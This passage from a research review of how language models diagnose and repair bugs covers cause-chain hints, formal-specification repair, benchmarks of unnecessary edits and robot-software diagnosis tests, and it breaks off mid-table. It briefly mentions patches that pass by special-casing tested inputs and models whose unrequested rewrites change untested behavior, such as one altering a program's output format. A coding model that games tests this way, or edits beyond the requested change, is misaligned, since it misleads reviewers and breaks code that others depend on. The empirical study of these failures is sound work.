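To test whether the content of the chain mattered, the researchers gave each issue the chain of another issue from the same project, the same kind of placebo as Li and Li's swapped error messages. The swapped chains had the same format and almost exactly the same typical length, and they looked just as plausible.

They tested this and several other variants with Qwen3.5 and two of the agents. The table gives the number of issues resolved out of 300. The first two rows are averages over three runs.

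| Added to the issue | mini-SWE-agent | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118.0 | 51.7 |
| Cause chain | 198.3 | 173.0 |
| Another issue's chain | 119 | 54 |
| Same causes in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Only the locations of the causes | 125 | 66 |
| Failing tests and their output | 150 | not run |
| Ten most suspicious functions | 126 | not run |
| Cause chain, failing tests and their output | 234 | not run |

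Both agents did about as well with a swapped chain as with no chain. If the gain had come from the prompt's length, its format or a general push to investigate, a swapped chain would have produced the same gain. Nearly all of the gain therefore depends on information about the particular failure. The studies of file and line hints lack this control.

It doesn't test what happens when a diagnosis is subtly wrong, such as one that identifies the right function but gives a false cause. That kind of error could do real harm, whereas an agent can probably recognise that a diagnosis about some other part of the project is irrelevant and ignore it.

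Reducing the chain to its locations left only 9% of the gain for mini-SWE-agent and 12% for RepairAgent, which fits the small effects of location hints in the other experiments. The conditions and values carried most of the useful information. Shuffling the causes removed about 60% of the gain, even though all the facts were still there. The shuffled version also dropped the words "LEADS TO" between the causes, but replacing "LEADS TO" with "THEN" while keeping the original order made no detectable difference. So the order seems to help the agent reconstruct what happened.

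### Could the chains give away what the tests require?

The swapped chain shows that the content matters, but some of that content may not be diagnosis. FORECAST builds its chains from the developers' tests, which also determine whether an issue counts as resolved. Three of the five agents never see those tests. If an issue is vague, a chain could reveal which functions the tests call and with what kinds of values, and so help the agent work out what the developers wanted.

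This probably explains part of the gain. When mini-SWE-agent got the failing tests and their output instead of the chain, it kept 40% of the improvement. The output contains expected values, like the test details that greatly helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the comparison by Yen and colleagues.

The researchers reply that the chain also helps agents that already run the developers' tests. RepairAgent gained 45.0 points with Haiku 4.5 and 40.0 with Qwen3.5, more than any other agent. AutoCodeRover gained 10.3 and 20.0 points with the same models, respectively. Both agents had a ranking of suspicious functions from the same test runs, whether or not they were given the chain.

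This is a good reply, but RepairAgent's numbers may not be representative. The researchers adapted it from Java, and with Qwen3.5 it resolved only 16.7% of issues on its own, fewer than any agent that couldn't see the tests. Because RepairAgent uses its tests so poorly, it has a lot to gain from a better summary of them. AutoCodeRover had the highest starting resolution rate, so its gain is probably a better guide to what the chain adds once an agent has the tests.

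If the chains mainly filled in missing requirements, they should help less when the issue is well specified. SWE-bench Lite shares 93 issues with SWE-bench Verified, whose issues people have checked for quality. On these, the chains raised the share resolved from 65.8% to 86.7% with Haiku 4.5 and from 45.2% to 73.3% with Qwen3.5. Those gains are about as large as the overall ones, which suggests that leaked requirements don't explain most of the effect.

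The researchers also checked whether any chains revealed the fix. Four contained a condition on a line that the developers edited or a value that appeared only in their new code, but none stated the new behavior. Only 55% of the chains included a file that the developers changed. With Haiku 4.5, agents gained 20.7 points from the other 45%, nearly as much as the 23.7 points they gained from the chains that did include one.

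That last result also limits what the experiment shows about diagnosis. In the two samples of 50 resolved issues, about half of the chains contained no cause near the fault. Such a chain isn't a complete diagnosis, because it doesn't identify where and why the program is wrong. It gives the agent evidence about how the failure unfolds, but the agent still has to work out the fault and the correction.

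### Would more fresh attempts have done as well?

Smytzek and colleagues did not compare the chain with several fresh attempts at equal cost. But they ran each agent three times without the chain on Qwen3.5, and their figures set an upper limit on the combined success of those runs.

Mini-SWE-agent resolved more issues in its worst single run with the chain than it could have in three runs without it, even with a perfect judge to pick the right patch each time. The worst run with the chain resolved 196 issues, while the three runs without it resolved 121, 119 and 114. Across all the agents, no two runs of the same set-up disagreed on more than 73 issues. Two runs that resolve *A* and *B* issues and disagree on *D* together resolve (*A* + *B* + *D*)/2, so the first two runs without the chain resolved at most 156 different issues. By the same formula, the first and third runs together resolved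 at most 154, so the third resolved at most 33 that the first had missed. The three runs therefore resolved at most 189 different issues.

Those three attempts also used about ten times as many tokens as one run with the chain, which cut mini-SWE-agent's average from 2.0 million tokens per run to 0.62 million. The same ceiling shows that three fresh attempts could not match the chain for SWE-agent (at most 143 issues, against 163 with the chain) or RepairAgent (at most 122, against 170). For AutoCodeRover and Agentless, the ceiling is too loose to show whether they could. Haiku 4.5 ran only once without the chain, so there is no such check for it.

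Besides tokens, FORECAST used a median of 40 minutes of computing time per issue, and more than three hours for 21 issues. It also needs a test that reproduces the failure, which many bug reports don't include.

### Computed diagnoses for formal specifications

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares diagnosis-based repair directly with resampling, though outside ordinary programming. Models translated word problems into formal specifications for a solver. The problems involved logic, planning, and constraint problems such as scheduling. A specification can run without error and still describe the wrong problem, so execution feedback is often empty.

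The DRAGO system looks for faults with fixed checks instead of asking a model, and it never has access to the correct answer. Some checks compare the specification with the problem text, for example to confirm that it declares as many objects as the text mentions. Others run the solver again. If a set of constraints has no solution, DRAGO removes blocks of them to find which ones conflict. Each finding includes the affected part, the evidence and a suggested repair. The model then rewrites the specification, and DRAGO keeps the new version only if it still runs and the checks find fewer faults.

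With four models, from Qwen3-Coder 30B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DRAGO scored 12.9 points higher on average than a single attempt and 8.7 points higher than repair based on the model's own critique.

For the two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the researchers also sampled three fresh specifications per problem. They scored these in two ways: first by using an automatic rule to pick one of the three, and then by assuming a perfect judge, so that a problem counted as solved if any of the three was right. DRAGO used one draft and at most one round of repair.

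| Area | One attempt | Three attempts, automatic choice | Three attempts, perfect judge | DRAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 78.6% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Constraint problems | 39.2% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 59.9% |
| Planning | 68.9% | 69.7% | 71.9% | 70.2% |

DRAGO beat even the perfect judge on logic and constraint problems. It lost to the judge on planning, where errors in the benchmark cap the possible score at about 81%. Fresh attempts helped little because the models kept making the same mistakes. On one set of 500 logic problems, Sonnet 4.6's three attempts disagreed on only seven. Resampling works when errors vary between attempts, so a diagnosis is most valuable when the model keeps repeating the same ones.

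DRAGO's rule for accepting rewrites could explain some of its lead, so the researchers added the same rule to the models' self-critique. The computed diagnosis still did better in 16 of 20 comparisons, by 7.1 points on average. They didn't try swapped findings, but the result is strong evidence that the quality of the diagnosis matters.

DRAGO's findings include many false alarms, and people had to write the checks for each formal language. On the logic problems, DRAGO raised a serious finding for 95.3% of the Claude models' wrong specifications but also for 42.6% of the correct ones. The acceptance rule then blocked nearly all the rewrites that would have made a correct answer wrong. Across all models and problems, DRAGO broke 1.3% of the initially correct specifications.

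The same models did much worse when they had to find the faults themselves. On the logic problems, the Claude models flagged 90.6% of the correct specifications as faulty in their own reviews. Across all four models, repair based on self-critique broke 11.8% of correct specifications. On planning, it lowered Sonnet 4.6's score from 79.7% to 70.3%.

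## Do the model's edits fall on the fault?

Models usually edit the faulty code, but many also change a lot of the code around it. In the main benchmark with planted bugs, nine models fixed 67% to 84% of the bugs, and 28% to 60% of the lines they edited were unnecessary. The amount of unnecessary editing depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt, so it is weak evidence of whether the model understood the bug.

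### How the benchmark plants and scores bugs

To score where an edit falls, researchers have to know where the fault is. Zhu and colleagues therefore built the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* out of correct programs and planted the bugs themselves. Its larger set, PDB-Single, uses tasks from LiveCodeBench and from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks that call many software libraries. The pipeline has four steps:

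1. A language model gets a task, a correct solution and a type of bug, such as a wrong boundary check. It adds, deletes or changes one line.
2. The pipeline keeps the faulty program only if it fails the task's tests.
3. It combines up to four of these bugs in one program, at least three lines apart, so that fixing one should not affect another.
4. It drops the programs that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly, which leaves 5,751.

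A repair can fix one bug and miss another, so the pipeline has to test each bug separately. It matches each bug with the closest edits the model made. For each one, it then builds a program that combines the model's edits for that bug with the known fixes for all the others. If that program passes the tests, the model has fixed the bug.

For a program with *k* bugs, let *Pᵢ* be 1 if the model fixed bug *i* and 0 if it didn't. Let *Eᵢ* be the number of lines in the known fix, and *N* the number of lines the model edited. Then

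bug recall = (*P*₁ + … + *Pₖ*) / *k*

edit precision = (*P*₁*E*₁ + … + *PₖEₖ*) / *N*

Suppose a program has two one-line bugs, and the model edits ten lines and fixes both. Recall is 2/2 = 1 and precision is 2/10 = 0.2. If the ten edits had fixed only one bug, recall would be 0.5 and precision 0.1.

This strict count would penalize a sound fix that takes two lines instead of one, so the benchmark allows a few extra lines per bug (two in PDB-Single). It searches the model's edit for the shortest run of lines that still fixes the bug and credits that many lines, up to *Eᵢ* + 2, so unrelated changes still lower precision. In the example, precision stays at 0.2 if one line is enough for each fix and rises to 6/10 = 0.6 if each fix needs three.

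### Similar pass rates, very different edits

Each model got the task and the faulty program, with an instruction to fix only the bugs and make minimal edits.

| Model | Edit precision | Bug recall | Programs passing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 56.6% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
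| Grok Code Fast | 54.6% | 66.5% | 58.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 51.7% | 75.6% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.4% | 70.0% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests about equally often, but Sonnet's precision was 32 points higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking had the best pass rate and the second-worst precision. The filter in step 4 makes all the models look less precise than they usually are. Before filtering, GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of 50.3% and Sonnet 78.1%.

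Even a strict precision of 39.7% is much higher than a complete rewrite would get. A model that changed every line of a 30-line program with two one-line bugs would get 7%.

The recall column is flawed. A program that passes every test should count as having all its bugs fixed, so average recall should never be lower than the pass rate. It is 1.4, 4.4 and 7.8 points lower for DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking. These are three of the four models with the lowest precision, and the likely reason is that the pipeline can't match a fix that is both in a different place and written differently. Zhu and colleagues consider recall accurate for more than 97.5% of the data, which is hard to reconcile with these gaps. The models that rewrite the most code probably fix more bugs than their recall suggests.

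A second set, PDB-Wild, has 484 programs with bugs that span several lines, 228 of them based on files from real software projects. It includes some newer models:

| Model | Edit precision | Bug recall | Programs passing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

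GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fixed almost the same share of the bugs, so the 17-point gap in their precision comes mostly from the other changes they made. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate and tied for the highest precision, so a model doesn't have to rewrite code to pass. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

### Retries fix more bugs but edit more lines

Zhu and colleagues also let models revise their repairs up to three times on 500 of the programs. In one version, the model saw its earlier failed answers. In the other, it also saw the tests and the error messages. Both versions raised pass rates and recall compared with a single attempt, but precision stayed flat or fell, and it was often lower with the tests and error messages than without them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest precision of the systems that received test feedback,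 at only about 50%.

Precision is the share of edited lines that fixed bugs, so a model that fixes more bugs should become more precise unless it also edits more lines. Precision stayed flat across the retries while fixes increased, so the extra fixes came through wider changes. The researchers conclude that models treat a failed test as a reason to rewrite more broadly, not as a clue to where the bug is. The data fit that conclusion, but the experiment had no placebo feedback, so extra attempts alone could have raised the pass rate.

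### What the unnecessary edits look like

The researchers inspected 240 imperfect repairs by hand. Among the repairs that passed the tests and fixed every bug but had imperfect precision, they found:

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Also changed code that was already correct | 66.8% |
| Made a correct fix that was longer than necessary | 13.7% |
| Added a redundant check | 9.8% |
| Rewrote the whole program | 7.8% |
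| Fixed a real bug that the reference solution had missed | 1.9% |

Complete rewrites were rare in this sample, although the paper's subtitle emphasizes them. Most of these repairs combined a correct fix with changes to other code. Separately, experienced Python programmers rated how targeted each patch was, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the precision score (rank correlation 0.72).

In 39.2% of the inspected repairs that failed the tests, the model had fixed every planted bug but introduced a new one. In these cases the model had found the faults, and its extra edits caused the failures.

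### A few words in the prompt change the edits

The models in the PDB-Single table were explicitly told to edit as little as possible. When the researchers dropped that instruction, precision fell for every model they tried. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points, GPT-5.1-Codex did not reach 20%, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed below 60%. Much of the difference in precision between debuggers can therefore come from how well they follow this instruction.

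Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured the effect of adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt across 50 model settings. They used fixed rules, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, to plant one or two bugs in each of 400 short BigCodeBench functions. Half the functions needed a change to only one token. Their measure, excess edit distance, is the share of tokens the model changed minus the share that the known fix changes, so a score of 0 means the repair was as small as the known fix.

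| Model | Pass rate, plain prompt | Excess edits | Pass rate, longer prompt | Excess edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |
| Average of 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

The extra words in the prompt reduced unnecessary edits in all 50 settings and raised the pass rate in 40. In one example with the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 corrected a one-line boundary error by deleting five lines and adding 60, most of them to check and clean the input. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

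Asking a model for minimal changes doesn't always raise its pass rate. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, gave two older models this instruction for 352 faulty designs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Gemini 2.0 Flash's pass rate rose from 56.7% to 68.0%, but GPT-4's fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. The paper also proposes a stricter score, fixₚ@k, which works like pass@k but counts a correct repair only if it edits at most *p* times as many lines as the known fix. With *p* = 1 and one attempt, the instruction raised GPT-4's score from 2.3% to 22.1%, so GPT-4 made far more small correct repairs despite making fewer correct repairs overall.

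### Does a large edit mean that the diagnosis is missing?

When asked to preserve the code, GPT-5.5 made edits with about half the excess and passed slightly more often. The ten-word request contained no information about the bug, so the model could evidently find a smaller sufficient change in many of these cases but made larger edits by default. This is a good reason to doubt Ke and colleagues' argument that a model that over-edits has failed to locate the bug. Zhu, Lim and Kan similarly suggest that the models behave as if the job were to deliver robust code, while the benchmark measures whether they restore the original.

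Other results also suggest that large edits don't come from poor diagnosis. GPT-5.5's excess was 0.299 both with and without high reasoning effort, whereas more reasoning should have reduced it if the cause were too little thought about the bug. Of the six bug types that caused the most over-editing, wrong slice boundaries had both the highest pass rate (87.4%) and the most unnecessary edits. Smytzek and colleagues' cause chains greatly raised agents' success rates, but median patch sizes differed by at most two lines on issues that an agent resolved both with and without the chain. That comparison leaves out issues resolved only with the chain, so it can't rule out an effect on harder bugs.

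Even with the instruction, GPT-5.1-Codex made many unnecessary edits. Either it follows such instructions poorly or it can't always tell which of its changes the fix requires, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between the two.

A model can also make a small, correct edit without working out why the program failed. Many planted bugs are a single wrong operator or an off-by-one number in otherwise conventional-looking code, so changing the most unusual-looking operator back to the usual one can give perfect precision and recall. This is probably easier with bugs planted by fixed rules. Zhu and colleagues had language models write the bugs instead because, in a pilot, frontier models scored at least 90% on both precision and pass rate with simple rule-based bugs. Neither benchmark scores the model's explanation of the cause, so a correct edit in the right place is evidence of fault localization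 but only indirect evidence of diagnosis.

### Patches in real projects

Planted bugs have a known location, but most real changes have several acceptable solutions. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) evaluate patches without relying on a single correct fix. They split a successful patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines, undo one block at a time and rerun the tests. They count a block as necessary if the tests fail without it. They applied this method to 6,728 patches for SWE-bench Verified by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, and to the developers' own patches.

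The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. Of the blocks that changed code, 88.7% were necessary on average, compared with 86.4% for the developers. These models are much more recent than those in the benchmarks with planted bugs, so this result is the best available evidence that current agents don't simply regenerate code in large projects.

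The edits were also mostly in the right area. About 82% of the agents' code blocks fell inside functions that the developers had also changed. This measure is coarse because a function can be long, and it covers only patches that passed.

The comparison with developers depends on how strict the check is. Tests miss some intended behavior, so the researchers also had GPT-6.1 Sol write small programs to compare what the code did with and without each supposedly unnecessary block. They counted a block as necessary if it changed the program's behavior in the same way as the developers' patch. With this stricter check, the agents were 4.5 points behind the developers instead of 2.3 points ahead. A block can also be necessary for passing the tests without addressing the cause of the fault. If a patch passes only because it special-cases the tested input, removing the special case makes the tests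 fail, so the method counts it as necessary.

Agents added 83% of the unnecessary code while writing the fix, and only 4% while exploring the code or reproducing the failure. They were also poor at recognizing it afterward. When asked to justify every block of their patches and drop the ones they couldn't justify, models dropped only 35.5% of the unnecessary blocks, and about a third of the blocks they dropped were necessary.

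According to Goel and colleagues, *Refine After Generation* (2026) found that instructions to keep patches small barely helped in real projects. This may be because much of the extra material in the patches is tests, or because agents that already make few unnecessary changes have less to cut.

### Is rewriting a fault at all?

Researchers disagree about how much unnecessary editing matters. The main argument against it is that someone has to review the change. In a study by Zhu, Lim and Kan, three developers compared 100 pairs of correct repairs. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with fewer excess edits in 94.8% of cases.

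More seriously, a rewrite can change behavior that no test covers. In one repair that passed its tests, GPT-5.5 fixed a program that records processor use, but also changed its output from one record per line to a single JSON array. Any program that reads the file line by line would break. GPT-5.5 classified 35% of all 530 heavily edited repairs that passed, from five frontier models, as changing outputs or side effects. On SWE-bench Verified, 89% of the unnecessary code blocks that Goel and colleagues checked changed what the program did.

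However, people usually want the code to pass first, and Jha found that on short tasks a fresh solution often has a higher pass rate than a targeted edit. Some of the extra material in models' edits is also useful. The tests that agents added to SWE-bench projects caught 68.1% of small artificial bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) warns against treating the developers' patch as the correct size, and notes that a long but explicit change can be easier to understand than a short, complicated one. Zhu, Lim and Kan found partial support for this in a manual audit, where 17 of 100 repairs with many excess edits were valid alternative fixes.

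Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different kind of code in mind. For a ten-line function with thorough tests and no other users, a rewrite has almost no downside, and the pass rate is a sensible way to choose between methods. In maintained software, other code may depend on behavior that nobody has tested, so a passing test suite is weaker evidence that a rewrite is safe.

Cleaning up a patch afterward is also hard. Goel and colleagues tried removing every block that wasn't needed to pass an agent's own tests and the project's existing tests. This eliminated 67.3% of the unnecessary code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were necessary, and 10.9% of the patches no longer solved the task.

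## Can a model repair a program without identifying the cause?

A model can repair a program without identifying the cause, and current models often do. On 50 tasks involving robot software with two planted faults, Claude Opus 5.5 produced repairs that passed every hidden check on 49, but only 17 of those 49 repairs removed both faults. When it had to name the cause without seeing the code, it named both faults on 10 of the 50 tasks. Models are much better at locating one wrong line in a short program they can read. The best current models find nearly every planted fault of that kind.

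Repair and diagnosis need separate scores because either can succeed without the other. A patch may remove one of two faults or hide a symptom, and a model that identifies the cause may still write a bad patch. Scoring the edited lines shows where a model made changes but not which cause it identified. Researchers can test diagnosis directly by asking the model for an answer they can check, such as the faulty line, the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, or a cause from a list.

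### A fault that does harm only alongside another

Dan built the RoboDx tasks by introducing small bugs into working navigation software for a simulated robot, which has to drive along a route of waypoints. The paper's running example has two bugs. The first is in the heading gain, which determines how sharply the robot turns when it strays from the route. The gain is cut from 2.0 to 0.2, so the robot corrects its course too slowly to reach every waypoint. The second bug removes a cap on the commanded speed.

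The controller normally caps the speed command at the robot's maximum of 0.6 meters per second, then lowers it while the robot points away from its target. Suppose the uncapped command for a distant waypoint is 3 meters per second and the controller halves it during a turn. With the cap, the robot turns at 0.3 meters per second. Without the cap, halving gives 1.5, which a later line of code cuts to 0.6, so the robot turns at full speed. It swings wide if it steers sluggishly, though a robot that steers well can cope.

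A hidden verifier runs unit tests and 21 simulated missions that the agent never sees. It also shifts and rotates the whole map and checks that the robot's path moves with it.

| Faults in the code | Hidden missions failed, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Low heading gain only | 6 |
| Missing speed cap only | 0 |
| Both | 16 |

Opus restored the gain but not the cap. Its repair still passed every hidden check because the missing cap does no visible harm once the robot steers properly.

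### What the repairs left behind

The same thing happened with every model on the 50 two-fault tasks:

| Model | Repairs that passed every hidden check | Of these, removed both faults |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 17 |
| GPT 6.1 | 49 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 | 9 |

Opus scores lower than GPT 6.1 and Sonnet here mostly because the scoring counts a fault as removed if the model changes the wrong value to any other value. GPT 6.1 and Sonnet often changed a sensor weight without restoring the original number. If only exact restorations count, Opus has 14 full repairs, GPT 6.1 has 11 and Sonnet has 10.

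Leaving many of the remaining faults was also excusable. Of the 32 that Opus left, 18 were constants whose correct value the documentation did not give. On tasks where the documentation specified the correct form of every harmless-looking fault, Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 passing repairs. The prompt also asked for minimal fixes. Without that request, Opus removed both faults on 24 of 50 tasks. Six of these were tasks it had previously passed without removing both faults, but in each of those six repairs it changed a sensor weight to a value other than the original.

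In another check, Opus worked on 20 of the tasks through a command line and left a fault in 12. In all 12 cases, the faulty line had appeared in the terminal output, but none of Opus's later commands referred to it. This suggests that agents stop looking once the robot drives correctly. Fixing the heading gain does cure the symptoms, so stopping there isn't quite the same as failing to diagnose the failure. Dan therefore asked for the cause in a separate test.

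### Naming the cause without the code

In the diagnosis test, the agent gets the documentation and the result of one mission, but not the code, because it might spot a one-line edit just by reading it. In the running example, it also gets a list of twelve possible causes, including the true pair of faults, each of those faults alone, other software faults, hardware problems such as undersized wheels, and no fault at all. The agent can then take measurements of the faulty robot, each of which uses 1 to 3 units of a total of 12, before it has to name the exact cause.

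Opus spent its whole budget on seven measurements. In one, the robot drove along a long straight and reached a top speed of 0.6 meters per second. Opus concluded that the speed cap was probably intact, since the robot had not exceeded its limit. But the later line of code holds the robot to 0.6 with or without the cap, so the measurement could not distinguish the two cases. In another mission, the robot circled nearly four times and never finished. Opus took this as a sign of low heading gain, which it named as the only fault, with a confidence of 0.5. But in the simulator, a robot with only that fault completes the mission, so the measurement ruled out Opus's answer.

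To show what the measurements allow, Dan compared the agents with two procedures that get the simulator's output for every possible cause. Both drop any cause whose simulated output differs from what the robot did. One buys its measurements at random. The other picks the measurement with the highest expected information gain per unit of cost:

(*H*(*S*) − E[*H*(*S* | *o*)]) / cost

Here *S* is the set of causes still possible, *H* is its entropy (the uncertainty in bits), and *o* is the result of the measurement. Twelve equally likely causes have an entropy of log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. A mission that uses 2 units and splits them into two groups of six removes 1 bit, or 0.5 bits per unit. A status report that uses 1 unit and separates a single cause from the other eleven removes about 0.41 bits, so the mission removes more uncertainty per unit.

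| Who made the diagnosis | One fault, of 44 | Two faults, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Random measurements with simulator output | 22 | 47 |
| Best measurements with simulator output | 44 | 50 |

Even randomly chosen measurements usually contained enough information to identify both faults, so poor choices of measurement explain little of the agents' failure. In 46 of Opus's 52 wrong answers, the measurements it had taken were enough to identify the true cause.

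### Predicting the consequences of a hypothesis

To diagnose a fault from behavior, a model has to predict what each possible cause would do and compare that with what happened. Dan separated these steps by giving four models the same measurements, chosen so that only the true cause would produce all of them in the simulator. In one version, the models also got the simulator's output for every possible cause. In another, they got their own predictions of that output, written before they saw any measurements.

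| Model | Measurements only, of 94 | With own predictions | With simulator output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 40 | 94 |
| GPT 6.1 | 36 | 39 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 28 | 93 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 | 30 | 89 |

The models could compare predictions with measurements almost perfectly, but only 14% to 18% of their own predictions matched the simulator to within 10% on every value. In a further test, Opus could choose its own measurements and use the simulator to see what any cause would produce, and it identified the cause on all 94 tasks.

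These results support Dan's conclusion that the models lack the simulator's output, but the test requires unusually precise predictions. In the running example, the robot with both faults finishes the first mission in 22 seconds, and a robot with only the low gain would take 20. No engineer could predict that difference from the documentation alone. If we compare only qualitative outcomes, such as whether a mission finishes, we can identify the true cause from the measurements on 4 of the 50 two-fault tasks. The four models got 0 to 5 of the 50 right without the simulator's output, so they may have been reasoning about as well as anyone could without doing the calculations.

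The simulator's output also makes the task very easy, since a plain text comparison solves all 94 tasks. The prompt omits the fact that a cause may consist of two faults. On 16 of the two-fault tasks, Opus named only one of the true faults, which may partly reflect a preference for simple answers. Unlike in this task, programmers doing ordinary debugging can read the code and run it with a suspected fault corrected. These results are a reason to let agents test their hypotheses by running something, but not to assume that they can't diagnose faults in code they can see.

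### How older models misread wrong programs

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a similar ability with the code visible to the model. They collected incorrect programs that look nearly right, which they call counterfeits. On HumanEval, for example, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10% of the tests. They mainly tested Code Llama 34B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B, with limited results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

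In one test, models were given a program without its task description and had to predict its output for a given input. All except GPT-4 often gave the output that a correct program would produce. With the first version of `second_largest`, this would mean predicting 2 for `[5, 5, 2]` when the program returns 5. A model that makes this mistake finds no conflict between the program and the task, so it has no error to diagnose. The same models were only about 60% accurate at judging whether a program was correct, compared with 50% for guessing and about 80% for GPT-4.

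The researchers then asked models to repair their own counterfeits, telling them only that the program had failed. For each problem, they compared the model's repair rate with its success rate on fresh attempts, which prevents a few easy problems from distorting the comparison. The best result was DeepSeek-Coder's on HumanEval, where repairs beat fresh attempts on 35 of 81 problems. In every other setting, repairs succeeded less often than fresh attempts on a strong majority of problems.

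Models have since become much better at predicting what code does. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 46% to 81% for earlier models and 93% to 98% for recent ones on CRUXEval, a benchmark that asks for the outputs of short functions. This ability may still depend on the code looking familiar. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) found that even GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 lost a lot of accuracy when loops were rewritten in an equivalent form.

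### Correcting a mistake without knowing what it is

The clearest evidence that a model can correct an error without understanding it comes from outside programming. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 chains of reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic. For most tasks, people marked the first wrong step, with almost perfect agreement. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in only 52.9% of the chains.

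The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake in its own reasoning:

1. They kept all the steps before the mistake and deleted the rest.
2. PaLM 2 wrote the next step again at temperature 1, with up to eight tries to produce something different from the original.
3. It then completed the chain at temperature 0.

As a placebo, they did the same from a randomly chosen step. The table shows how many of the originally wrong answers became correct.

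| Task | From the true mistake | From a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

PaLM 2 was given neither an explanation of the mistake nor the deleted step. It only sampled again from the point where the mistake occurred. Giving the model that location therefore helped a lot even without an explanation, although most answers stayed wrong. The experiment does not include fresh attempts at the whole problem, so it doesn't show whether resuming from the mistake works better than starting over.

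Tyen and colleagues' method worked better than the narrow edits in Jha's experiment, perhaps because PaLM 2 could rewrite everything after the mistake. In both experiments, models tended to repeat the same wrong text, so Tyen and colleagues allowed eight tries.

### Can models find their own mistakes now?

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues gave OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the numbered steps of its own failed reasoning about programming problems and asked it to find the first wrong one. They took this method from *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026). The model then made four new attempts, each resuming from just before that step.

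About half of the model's answers fell at or before the step that Claude Opus 4.5 identified as the first mistake, though a model that always chose the first step would meet this standard every time. When the model resumed at or before the mistake, at least one of the four attempts succeeded in 28.7% of cases, compared with 16.3% when it resumed after the mistake. This fits the finding that removing the mistake helps, but resuming earlier also replaces more of the reasoning, which brings the method closer to a fresh attempt.

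It is unclear whether models are worse at finding their own mistakes than mistakes from other sources. Gu and colleagues found no sign that models judged their own wrong programs less accurately than those of other models. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), however, found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors come from outside. It reports a "blind spot" of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" to the output prompted more corrections, so the models had at least some of the knowledge they needed. The two findings could both be right, since reviewing a finished program is a different task from interrupting an answer in progress. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested agents running GPT-5.6 and several open models, and concluded that the agents do not catch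 their own bugs.

### Finding planted faults in code

Current models are excellent at finding a planted fault when they know there is one. Daxerer and colleagues changed one expression in each of 610 short Python programs, for example by swapping a variable or altering a number by one. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8 27B the problem description and the faulty code, but no failing test, and asked each model to name the one line most likely to contain the fault. The researchers also rewrote the programs without changing their behavior, using edits such as renaming variables, adding dead code or restructuring loops.

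| Model | Original programs | Rewritten programs | Rewritten, with encouragement to run the code |
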